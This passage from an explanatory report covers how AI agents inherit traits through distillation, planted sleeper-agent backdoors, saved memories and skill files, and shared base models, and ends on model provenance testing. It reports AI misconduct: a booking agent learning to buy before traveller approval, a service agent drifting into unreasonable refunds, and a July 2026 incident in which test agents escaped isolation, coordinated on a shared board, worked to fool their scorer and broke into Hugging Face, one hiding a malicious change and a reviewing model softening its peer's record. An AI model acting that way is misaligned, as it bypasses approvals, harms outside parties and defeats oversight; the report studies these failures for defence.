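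Training often strengthened a related trait in the student more than the teacher's own trait. When the teacher's favourite was vermilion, training raised the probability of "vermilion" by only about 17% relative to a control student, but raised "scarlet" about 500-fold and "red" about 50,000-fold. An answer that starts out very improbable can rise that much and still be uncommon. In 678 of 900 cases, training strengthened some other trait more than the teacher's own.

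That figure still supports the original finding, because the teacher's trait came first in 222 of the 900 cases, and with 30 candidates chance alone would put it first in only 30. Specific transfer is therefore real but imprecise. The theorem allows for this imprecision because it concerns the teacher's whole change, not each part of it. If the teacher in the two-weight example had moved to $(0.2,\ -0.1)$, the student's first step would have been to $(0.01,\ 0.01)$, which is closer to the teacher overall even though $v$ has moved in the wrong direction.

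A test for the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss what the student learned. A builder who worries that a teacher spent customers' money too readily should also look for related habits, such as accepting paid extras or skipping confirmation. Zhao and Zhong studied colours and cities, not harmful traits, so this advice is an extrapolation. They also trained every student with LoRA at rank 8 and used the same base model for teacher and student.

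Filtering a teacher's outputs for visible signs of a trait does not guarantee that a student built on the same model will be free of it, but the evidence points to a narrower risk than the original headlines did. Filtering fails mainly under LoRA, for some traits and in familiar contexts. Hidden transmission is much less of a concern when the student comes from another model family, such as a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's text. In that case, the builder should worry first about what the text openly teaches.

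### Planted behaviour can outlast later training

The changes described so far are accidental, but someone earlier in a model's history could also deliberately plant a behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted such behaviours in test models and then applied standard safety training. The behaviours could survive this training and were most persistent in the largest models. In some cases, the training taught a model to hide the behaviour better.

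Planted behaviour can survive fine-tuning because training changes behaviour on the inputs it contains. If none of those inputs triggers the planted behaviour, training is unlikely to remove it. Fine-tuning on the travel company's booking transcripts would therefore probably leave in place anything planted before the download. The experimental result shows that this is possible, but it does not establish how many published models contain such behaviour.

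### What tests of the base model tell a builder

As with a new harness, the builder can learn more from a bad test result for the base model than from a good one. Training on the booking transcripts is unlikely to fix a weakness they don't address, but even harmless training can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

The most useful test compares the base model with the fine-tuned model. The travel company can test both with the dummy payment tool in the same harness. If the base model tries to pay without approval in 3 of 300 trials and the fine-tuned model does so in 30 of 300, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. LoRA makes this comparison easy because the company can switch off the added weights and recover the original model exactly.

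Some of the questions should have nothing to do with travel, because emergent misalignment appears outside the subject of the training. The test also needs many questions. If a model gives a misaligned answer 6% of the time, a tester has a 29% chance of seeing none in 20 questions ($0.94^{20} \approx 0.29$), but only about a 0.2% chance in 100. The company should run these tests under the system prompt it will use in service and under others, since a trait may appear with one prompt and not another.

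For a distilled model, the builder needs to know whether the teacher and student share a base model, which can be hard to establish if the supplier doesn't say. If they share one, the student can pick up traits from the teacher that aren't visible in the training data, so the builder has to test the student's behaviour as well as read the data. Training a student from a different model family avoids most of this hidden transfer, but the student inherits that family's own weaknesses.

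Even a thorough comparison can miss a planted behaviour if the tests never trigger it. The travel company can use the harness to limit the damage, for example by requiring the traveller to approve every payment. That check works the same way whatever the weights contain. The company also needs to record what it changed, since modifying a model can create further legal duties.

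## What do agents pass on through memory, skills and instruction files?

An agent can learn from its work and pass on what it has learned without any change to its weights. It saves text in files, and the harness puts that text into later prompts. Any agent that receives the files also receives the lessons in them, including any that are wrong.

### What carries the inheritance

A stored memory can be a record or a rule. A record contains the request, the agent's actions and the outcome. A rule is a conclusion the agent drew from its records, for example that business travellers prefer direct flights.

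A skill is a written procedure, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied can load skills from a file named SKILL.md. Some agents now write their own skills. In Hermes, a background agent regularly reviews the conversation and creates or revises skills without asking the user.

An identity file, such as OpenClaw's SOUL.md, describes the agent's character. An edit to it affects all later work, not just similar tasks.

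An agent that fills its context window or hands over a task may also leave its successor a summary, often without the evidence behind it.

### How one mistake becomes policy

The booking agent finds a cheap fare to Lisbon and waits for the traveller's approval, as the company requires. Meanwhile the fare sells out, and the task fails.

1. The agent saves a rule: "Cheap fares sell out. Buy first, then confirm." A better lesson would have been to warn the traveller that the fare might go.
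2. A week later, someone asks for a cheap flight to Rome. The harness searches the memory for similar cases, finds the rule and adds it to the prompt. The agent buys at once, the customer happens to be pleased, and the agent saves a record of a success.
3. The company sets up a second agent for train tickets and gives it a copy of the first agent's rules. The record of the Lisbon failure stays behind.
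4. An employee pastes the rules into the second agent's standing instructions. The harness now loads the mistake for every task, among the company's real policies, and nothing in the text marks it as one agent's guess.

None of the experiments described here followed a rule through all four steps, but several tested some of them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied retrieval in three agents. The more a new request resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its mistakes. To isolate the effect of mistakes, the researchers replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones and changed nothing else. For a driving agent that stored everything, the gap between the original and corrected versions widened as it did more tasks.

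Deleting the rule may not be enough, because the Rome purchase is still on file as a success and an agent that reviews it could infer "buy first" again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. The paper found that faulty rules were associated with earlier faulty rules, which is consistent with error reproduction but doesn't prove that one caused the other.

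The study's main experiment gave agents ten rounds of practice on household, shopping and science tasks in simulated environments, then tested them on new tasks. Averaged over three models, agents that kept only records succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% for those that kept only rules and 49.3% for those that kept both. Agents with no memory between tasks averaged about 41%, so memory helped overall, despite the study's title. The best design, at 59.9%, kept the records, wrote fresh guidance for a task when that seemed useful, and then discarded it.

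Wang and colleagues compared keeping this guidance for later tasks with discarding it. Keeping it lowered success on household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7% with Llama 4 Scout, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% with a stronger Qwen model. Part of the drop may come from agents reproducing earlier errors, and part may come from old advice that suits new tasks badly.

### Agents whose conduct gets worse

Those experiments measured success at tasks, while *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured conduct. One of its results resembles the Lisbon example. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of conversation between customers and a service agent, which they gave ten test requests every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. In the logs, the researchers found that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received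 a high rating. It had then come to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. They worked out this explanation afterwards, from a single scenario with few test requests, but it shows how one incident could be enough to change an agent's conduct.

For a larger test, they wrote 40 case histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models of 2025 as memories. In one, a medical agent had succeeded by reassuring patients. When a user then reported being shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Across the models, about 72% of responses repeated what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the business, compared with none without the memories. Since the researchers designed the histories to make a bad shortcut look successful, the 72% measures how readily models copy such a history, not how often one arises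 in practice.

The third experiment used memories that an agent had written itself. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests with an empty memory and 54.4% with its saved strategies. Harmful compliance rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the remaining quarter of responses with saved strategies were neither refusals nor successes. This resembles the loss of refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data, except that here the weights never changed. The experiment didn't test unrelated text of the same length, so it can't separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of a longer prompt.

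Skills can also become unsafe when an agent reuses them elsewhere. In 25 pairs of tasks, the first task gave an agent a reason to write a small tool, and the second was similar but had a security risk. Eight models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In about half of those cases the tool was flawed, and in the rest the tool was sound but the agent skipped a check that the new situation required.

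*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), by other researchers, also compares models with and without accumulated memory. It attributes the danger to saving highly rated interactions as examples for later.

### Lamarckian inheritance

The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Lin, Deng and colleagues argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey from June 2026, that agents inherit in this way. A lesson that an agent learns can be in its successor's files the next day, whereas in Darwin's account a useful trait spreads over generations because its carriers leave more offspring.

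They draw two conclusions about what builds up. The first concerns private data. If each agent inherits its predecessor's memory whole, the tenth in line may hold traces of ten different groups of users, and none of those users agreed to share anything with the later agents' customers. The second concerns errors. A loss of 1% in safety per generation might escape notice at each step, but over 50 generations it would add up to

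$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%.$$

Both conclusions come from reasoning rather than measurement. The 1% figure is assumed, and the formula applies only if the loss stays constant and no one corrects it. The refund agent's behaviour, by contrast, changed suddenly. The argument about private data holds only if nobody filters the memory before handing it on. The survey does cite measured leaks in multi-agent systems, where 68.8% of tests on internal messages exposed private data, compared with 27.2% for ordinary outputs. That result concerns agents working together rather than successive generations.

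Lin and colleagues also argue that an agent tends to discard safety lessons, because they rarely help it finish a task, and that a forgotten memory is gone unless someone restores it. The first claim is plausible, but the second is too strong for agents that keep their records, because an agent can infer a lost rule from them again, whether good or bad.

For the survey's own measurements, the researchers ran Hermes and OpenClaw on GPT-5 and gave each system 40 harmful inputs, three times each. Hermes's background review turned all 40 into saved skills. A security scanner checks skills that users install by a separate route, but it blocked only one of the 40 there. OpenClaw held all 40 for the user's approval.

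These rates show only that harmful text can become permanent in one agent, not that the agent passes it on or that the text does damage. OpenClaw's perfect score also assumes that users read what they approve. The survey contradicts itself in places. For example, its conclusion reports that the scanner blocked five of eight inputs. It also describes OpenClaw's core as keeping nothing between sessions, which is hard to reconcile with the editable memory and character files that Lewis described. The finding that one system has an approval step and the other doesn't is better supported than the percentages.

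### Files compared with weights

| Carrier | Can a person read it? | Can a person delete it? | Does it work with another base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of a task | Yes, though it may be long | Yes, but rules drawn from it remain | Usually |
| Rule or summary | Yes, but often without the evidence | Yes, but records made under it remain | Usually |
| Skill file | Yes; any code takes expertise to check | Yes, one copy at a time | If the new agent has the same tools |
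| Identity file | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the new model may act on it differently |
| Weights | No | Not trait by trait, though a builder can return to an earlier version | No |

Files are easier to inspect and repair than traits learned in training, but they also spread more easily between models. Hidden traits in training data mostly pass between models with the same starting weights, whereas the 40 case histories affected all seven models they were tried on, GPT-5 the least and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most. A company that replaces its base model but keeps the agent's files will therefore probably keep some of the old agent's habits.

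An attacker could also plant a harmful memory without access to the model's training. A malicious instruction normally stops working when the session ends, but one saved to memory can influence later sessions and later agents after the attacker has gone.

### Defences

Reviewing material before an agent saves it is the best-supported practice. Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for agents built mainly on GPT-4o-mini, and the table shows the success rate under each.

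| Agent's task | Initial examples only | Save everything | Save what a model approves | Save what matches the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying medical records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Predicting a car's path | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Identifying network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than learning nothing new, though only slightly for network attacks. The last column stands in for a careful human reviewer and is probably optimistic, because a real reviewer seldom knows the correct answer. The results also cover only accuracy, so they don't show that review prevents harmful conduct.

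Less evidence supports review before copying. Shao and colleagues asked agents to adopt software projects with hidden malicious code. A Qwen model refused 7% of them, and 69% when told to check for safety first. Every project was malicious, so the test didn't measure how many harmless ones a warier agent would also reject.

When Xiong and colleagues deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved recently, memory shrank by 60% to 85% and success changed by less than two percentage points. But this rule would keep "buy first" for as long as customers kept asking for cheap fares. A better target is any record that repeatedly leads to poor results. Deleting those records raised success on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when the judge of those results knew the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when the judge was a model. Neither OpenClaw nor Hermes lets memories or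 skills expire, according to Lin and colleagues.

A label can indicate how much weight an agent should give a memory. In the coding experiment, instructing the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. With the case histories, the same approach cut unsafe responses from about 72% to 51%.

Labels of origin have a different purpose, which is to help find what a bad rule has affected. For their analysis, Wang and colleagues labelled each record with the identifiers of the rules in the prompt at the time, and kept those labels after the rules were gone. With such labels, the travel company could delete "buy first", then find the Rome purchase and every other booking made under that rule before the agent learned from them again. Each copy of the rule would need to keep its label too. Otherwise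 someone would have to search the train agent's instructions by hand, and might miss the rule if an employee had reworded it.

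## What happens when many agents share one model?

The "buy first" rule reached the train agent because an employee copied a file. If a fault lies in the model, every agent on that model already has it without any copying. Those agents may then fail on the same input or on the same day, which is called correlated failure, though sharing a model doesn't by itself make each agent fail more often. Correlated failure weakens any safeguard in which one agent is supposed to catch another's mistake.

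### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose $N$ agents each have a probability $p$ of failing on a given day. Let $X_i$ be 1 if agent $i$ fails and 0 if it doesn't, so that each $X_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$. If the failures of any two agents have correlation $r$, their covariance is $r\,p(1-p)$. The variance of the total number of failures adds up $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances:

$$Np(1-p) + N(N-1)\,r\,p(1-p) = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r].$$

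If $N$ agents each fail with probability $p$, the average number of failures is $Np$, however correlated the failures are. With 1,000 agents and a 1% daily chance of failure for each, the average is ten failures a day, but the spread around that average depends heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation $r$ | Average failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 |
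| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 |

A thousand agents form almost 500,000 pairs, so a correlation of 0.01 between the agents in each pair more than triples the standard deviation of their total. Nobody would notice a correlation that small by comparing two agents.

If the agents' failures are independent, a day without failures almost never happens ($0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$). If they are perfectly correlated, 99 days in 100 have no failures, and all 1,000 agents fail on the remaining day. A company that watched perfectly correlated agents for 30 days would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures.

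The spread matters when damage grows faster than the number of failures. The travel company's staff can rebook ten stranded customers by hand, but not 1,000. If each failure always cost €50, the company could mostly ignore the correlation, provided it had enough cash to get through a bad day.

The formula gives the spread of daily failures but not the shape of their distribution. A correlation of 0.1 could mean that all the agents fail on one day in 1,000 and about ten fail on most other days, or that days with several dozen failures are common.

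The correlation $r$ is also not a fixed property of a model. For example, two booking agents on the same model will fail together if an airline redesigns its payment page and the model misreads the new layout, but agents with unrelated tasks may rarely fail together. Different harnesses could also lower $r$, because Gringras found that a harness can change which questions a model gets right.

### Why firms might all choose the same tool

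Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the argument that this can harm firms that share a model when they compete to hire people. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the shared model is the most accurate one available.

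Two firms each hire one of three candidates. Ana is worth 10 to either firm, Ben 1 and Carl 0. A coin toss decides which firm picks first. Any ranking of the candidates is either correct or exactly reversed. Each firm has a human reviewer who reverses the order 35% of the time, independently of the other firm's reviewer. An algorithm reverses it 20% of the time, but gives both firms the same ranking.

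- If both firms use the algorithm, they hire Ana and Ben 80% of the time, for a total value of 11, and Carl and Ben 20% of the time, for a total of 1. The average is 9.0.
- If both use their own reviewers, they miss Ana only when both rankings are backwards, which happens 12% of the time. The average total is 9.3.

The reviewers do better as a pair because the firm that picks second can still find the candidate the other one overlooked. However, if only one firm gave up the algorithm, its average would fall from 4.5 to 4.2, so both keep it. Agent builders who each sensibly choose the best model could end up in the same position. But if the algorithm erred only 15% of the time, the shared ranking would be worth 9.5 and both firms would be better off with it.

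Monoculture can also harm the people being judged. Kim and colleagues cite Bommasani and colleagues (2022) on "systemic exclusion", in which every employer rejects the same applicant because they all use the same system. Bommasani and colleagues also studied whether systems that share components, such as training data or a base model, tend to produce correlated outcomes.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. All the firms were filling the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms use one ranking, three-quarters of applicants get no interview, however many firms there are. If 20 firms each rank applicants at random, about 0.3% get no interview ($0.75^{20}$). When each of 20 firms used a language model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

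Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but their decisions were still far from independent. Some of that 20% is fair, because competent judges filling the same job should agree on who is unsuitable, while random rankings would give even those applicants an interview somewhere. Peng and Garg (2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, counter that under monoculture about as many people get jobs in the end, and those who receive offers have more employers to choose from, so applicants may gain on average.

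### How often do different models make the same mistake?

A company that wants its agents to fail independently might build them on different models. To find out how much independence this provides, Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The Australian study by Reid and colleagues applies the 60% figure to all of the more than 350 models, but that figure comes from HELM alone.

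Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for having the same developer. Builders who choose the most accurate models are therefore choosing the ones whose errors overlap most.

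The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer once both have erred, while $r$ depends on how often they err on the same question, so the 60% is not a value of $r$. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) has evidence closer to $r$. All 37 models it tested missed the same 160 questions, out of more than 12,000. If failures were independent, even models that were wrong half the time would all miss a given question only about once in 137 billion. However, some questions are hard for every model, and the study found that some of the agreement came from faults in the test.

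*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement among newer models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 independent models were each right 75% of the time, a majority vote would be right on about 98% of questions. Comparing the vote with the best single model somewhat favours the single model, since a user may not know in advance which one will be best.

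These studies tested models on exam questions, not agents on long tasks. Different tools and memories could make agents that share a model less alike, while agents that read each other's work could become more alike even if they run on different models.

### When one agent checks another

Suppose an agent and its checker each fail on 1% of tasks, and a mistake gets through only if both fail. This happens with probability $p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the failure rate and $r$ is the correlation between their failures. If the failures are independent, one mistake gets through per 10,000 tasks. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about one in 900, or 11 times as many. With perfect correlation, it is one in 100, and the checker catches none of the agent's mistakes.

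Kim and colleagues found a version of this problem when they used models as judges. A judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same provider. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. A company that judges its agents with the model they run on may therefore get high scores on tasks the agents are failing.

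Reid and colleagues list a shared base model, training background or prompt among the conditions that make a group of agents prone to failure. One result is what they call false consensus, where agents can agree because they have the same blind spot or because they defer to what the others have already said. To reduce deference, they suggest hiding the agents' answers from one another at first and varying the order in which they contribute. This would not help with a shared blind spot, because each agent would make the same mistake alone. They recommend a mixture of models and prompts for that problem.

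An error can also spread when one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Reid and colleagues plausibly suggest that agents sharing one model are less likely to catch such errors. But Barrak's result, as they describe it, is better evidence for checking the plan early than for mixing models. They also recommend checking the final result against the user's original request, since each agent may do its own part correctly and still miss the purpose of the task.

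### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, an internal research model and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a program through one particular weakness. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep each one isolated, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

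Two published accounts describe what happened next. One is by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

1. Some agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. While looking for alternatives, they discovered that all the agents fetched software from the same internal store and could leave messages there. On 8 July, one agent posted a request for help on what became the main message board.
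2. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents gave out assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on.
3. The agents worked on ways to fool the program that would score them. Their written reasoning assumed that it would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, although OpenAI had not set up such a check.
4. Looking for clues about the scorer, agents turned to Hugging Face. They found login credentials that were exposed online, and on 11 July they broke into some of the company's working systems. About 700 agents joined the attack.
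5. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack a week later.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact their report. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, to read the transcripts.

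Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often took the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When they had a second Sol agent review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. They found no sign that Sol had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. This resembles the problem of a judge that shares the errors of the model it judges, although another company's model might have done no better.

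### Was it the model, the task or the message board?

The agents in the attack shared a model, but they also had similar tasks and a place to exchange messages, so the model may not be the only reason they failed together. The correlation $r$ would be high whether the agents failed separately for the same reason or one caused another to fail. Mixing models may help if they failed separately, but if one caused another to fail, the agents need to be kept apart.

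OpenAI's account of how it trained the internal model is good evidence that the model contributed to the attack. The company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. When OpenAI later reviewed the training runs, it found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for probing systems outside its task, and that agents had improvised ways to communicate. Every agent on that model started with the results of this training. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model, but this doesn't show that it was more likely than Sol to join, since the comparison also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

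Sharing a model may also have helped the agents cooperate. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often seemed to understand very terse messages immediately. They suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

But the task made a large difference too. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with solvable tasks apparently had little reason to use the board, even if they ran on the same model. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

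The board also mattered. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used it, so sharing a model was not enough to make an agent take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined in. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% once an agent had confirmed a working method.

The influence also crossed from one model to another. Agents on GPT-5.6 Sol used the board and took part in the attack. On 19 July, agents on a different internal model regained administrator access to the software store by using material that earlier agents had left there. The later agents inherited this material through shared files, even though they didn't share the earlier agents' weights. But all three models were OpenAI's, so the incident doesn't show what another company's model would have done.

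The harness probably mattered too. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they ran in its production harness with its standard system prompt. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, so an outside test would be valuable.

The most likely explanation is that training gave every copy of the model the tendency, while the impossible tasks and the board largely determined which copies acted on it. Researchers could test this by giving the same impossible tasks to agents with and without a way to communicate, and to agents built on models from several companies.

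### The case for having only a few models

Staufer points out that evaluators have fewer models to examine when agents share them. This matters most for rare flaws. Suppose testers can run 3,000 trials in total and are looking for a flaw that appears in 1% of trials. If they divide the trials evenly among 30 models, each model gets 100, and they have a 37% chance of missing the flaw in any one model that has it. With three models, each gets 1,000 trials, and that chance falls to about 0.004%.

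This advantage applies only to flaws that appear when the model is tested alone. Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) that effects can build up as one component passes its output to another. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the situation as a crisis, and a passing moment of stress ends up as a formal report. Testing the language model alone would not reveal this, however many trials the testers ran.

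Another advantage of a shared model is that one decision can reach every agent on it. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model and the models derived from it. But finding every copy took time, even inside one company. OpenAI had reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI also shut the models down rather than repairing them, and a developer has less control over copies that other companies hold.

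Adding a second model can also make failures more common. Suppose the travel company moves half of its 1,000 agents to a model that fails 2% of the time instead of 1%. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that agents on the same model always fail together and that the two models fail independently. The chance that every agent fails on a given day drops from 1% to 0.02%. But the average number of failures rises from 10 to 15 a day, and the chance that at least half the agents fail rises from 1% to about 3%. The change is worthwhile only if losing all the agents would be far worse than losing half. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because good models tend to make the same mistakes.

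A second model is easier to justify for a checker or a backup system, since the company needs those most when the first model has failed. For payments, the traveller's approval may still help more than either.

Before a company can mix models, it has to know which ones its agents use. Reid and colleagues recommend an audit of which agents share a base model, training data or prompts. Model names may not be enough to identify what agents share. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

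## How can one tell which model an agent runs on?

On 19 March 2026, Cursor, which makes a widely used programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2. In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, the company credited the improvement over earlier versions to "our first continued pretraining run", but did not name the model whose training it had continued.

A developer who posts as Fynn found the name within hours. VentureBeat reports that Fynn sent the tool's traffic through a program on a local computer and read the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in an outgoing request. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. Cursor soon confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer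 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery and describes the quarter as a share of pretraining only.

In a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

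Cursor therefore had permission, but its customers lacked information they might have needed. A company looking for a second model to check an agent built on Kimi K2.5 might have chosen Composer 2 and ended up with two versions of the same model. The discovery depended on an apparent oversight. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it quickly did the same for Composer 2.

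### What counts as descent

If three-quarters of the computing power was Cursor's, one could argue that Composer 2 is a new model. Cisco, the networking company, has published rules on such questions under the name Model Provenance Constitution. They treat two models as related if a causal chain connects their trained weights, which can happen in five ways:

- **Direct descent:** training starts from another model's trained weights.
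- **Indirect descent:** a student learns from a teacher by distillation.
- **Mechanical transformation:** someone compresses, prunes, merges or converts the weights.
- **Identity:** one file is an exact copy of the other.
- **Transitivity:** several of these links connect the models in sequence.

Cisco lists continued pretraining as a form of descent and sets no minimum share of compute. By this definition, Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5 whether the base took a quarter of the compute or a tenth. Its successor, Composer 2.5, also descends from Kimi K2.5, which Cursor now openly names as the base, though it says that 85% of the compute went into additional training. Cursor is also training a larger model from scratch, which would not descend from Kimi unless it learned from Kimi's outputs.

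The rules also exclude eight kinds of resemblance. For example, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B belong to the same family but don't count as related, because Meta trained each from scratch. This narrow definition suits licensing disputes, which concern particular weights. It is less useful to a company trying to avoid correlated failures, because models from the same developer often make the same mistakes even if neither descends from the other.

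Distillation is the hardest case. Cisco counts a distilled model as a descendant of its teacher, but doesn't count shared training data as descent. Training data now often includes text that other models wrote. If training on one generated web page counted as distillation, most recent models would presumably descend from several competitors' models. Cisco acknowledges that synthetic data makes the distinction less clear and promises to revise the rules. Counting only deliberate training on a teacher's outputs would be more workable, though a supplier's intentions are hard to check from outside.

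When the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco treats the models as independent, because it reasons that a false accusation does immediate harm while other checks will catch a missed relationship. That makes sense before accusing a company of breaking a licence. A security team searching for every model with a newly discovered flaw should instead treat ambiguous cases as related, because any descendant it misses stays in service.

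### What suppliers declare

The supplier's statement is the easiest evidence to get. The uploader can name the base model in the model card's text and, on Hugging Face, in the structured field for the parent tag, but can also leave it out of both.

An AI bill of materials is a more complete, machine-readable list of what went into a system. Two common formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP. Both were first designed to inventory ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets. The travel company's list could include its base model's exact version, the LoRA weights it added, the training data, the harness and the tools.

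The list could also include a hash of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the file does. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the listed one. But a hash can't show that two different files are related, and customers of a hosted model have no file to check.

A bill of materials also shows only the layers its author lists. In March 2026, a customer could have accurately listed "Composer 2, by Cursor" without knowing that it was built on another model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published that month, names Kimi K2.5 as the base.

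Cisco accepts official documents of this kind as proof if they name the parent and the method. It also accepts direct checks of the weights, and outside analysis if it is peer-reviewed or widely cited. It does not accept a name alone, so by this standard Fynn's identifier was a strong lead that still needed Cursor's confirmation.

### Asking the agent

Agents often give the wrong answer when asked which model they run on. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of the 41 models it tested claimed to come from the wrong developer. Five claimed to be OpenAI's, four DeepSeek's and four Anthropic's. Some models gave more than one false answer, depending on how the researchers asked.

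A model asked for its name gives a likely answer based on its training and its prompt, because it can't look up the name of its own weights file. The answer can be wrong, since the training data may include conversations in which another model gives its name, and the agent's builder can put any name in the system prompt. A false name is only weak evidence of distillation, because the model could have learned it from ordinary web pages.

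Indirect questions don't solve the problem of identifying an agent's model. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes models that direct users to another company's documentation or claim another model's abilities.

### Testing for descent

A tester can instead compare the model's outputs with those of a possible parent, without relying on the model's description of itself. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) bases such a test on the observation that a fine-tuned model usually keeps many of its parent's word choices.

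1. The tester writes short random prompts with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model would continue with "be".
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect, the candidate parent and several unrelated models, called controls, and records the first token (a word or part of one) of each reply.
3. For the candidate and each control, the tester calculates the share of prompts on which its token matches the suspect's.
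4. The tester declares descent only if the candidate's share exceeds every control's by more than luck could plausibly explain.

The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves that one model descends from another. Two coding models, for example, may agree often because programs follow strict rules, even if neither descends from the other.

Suppose that, on 1,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the candidate parent 620 times and with the closest control 480 times. If the two true rates were equal, the best estimate of both would be 0.55. The gap, measured in standard errors, is

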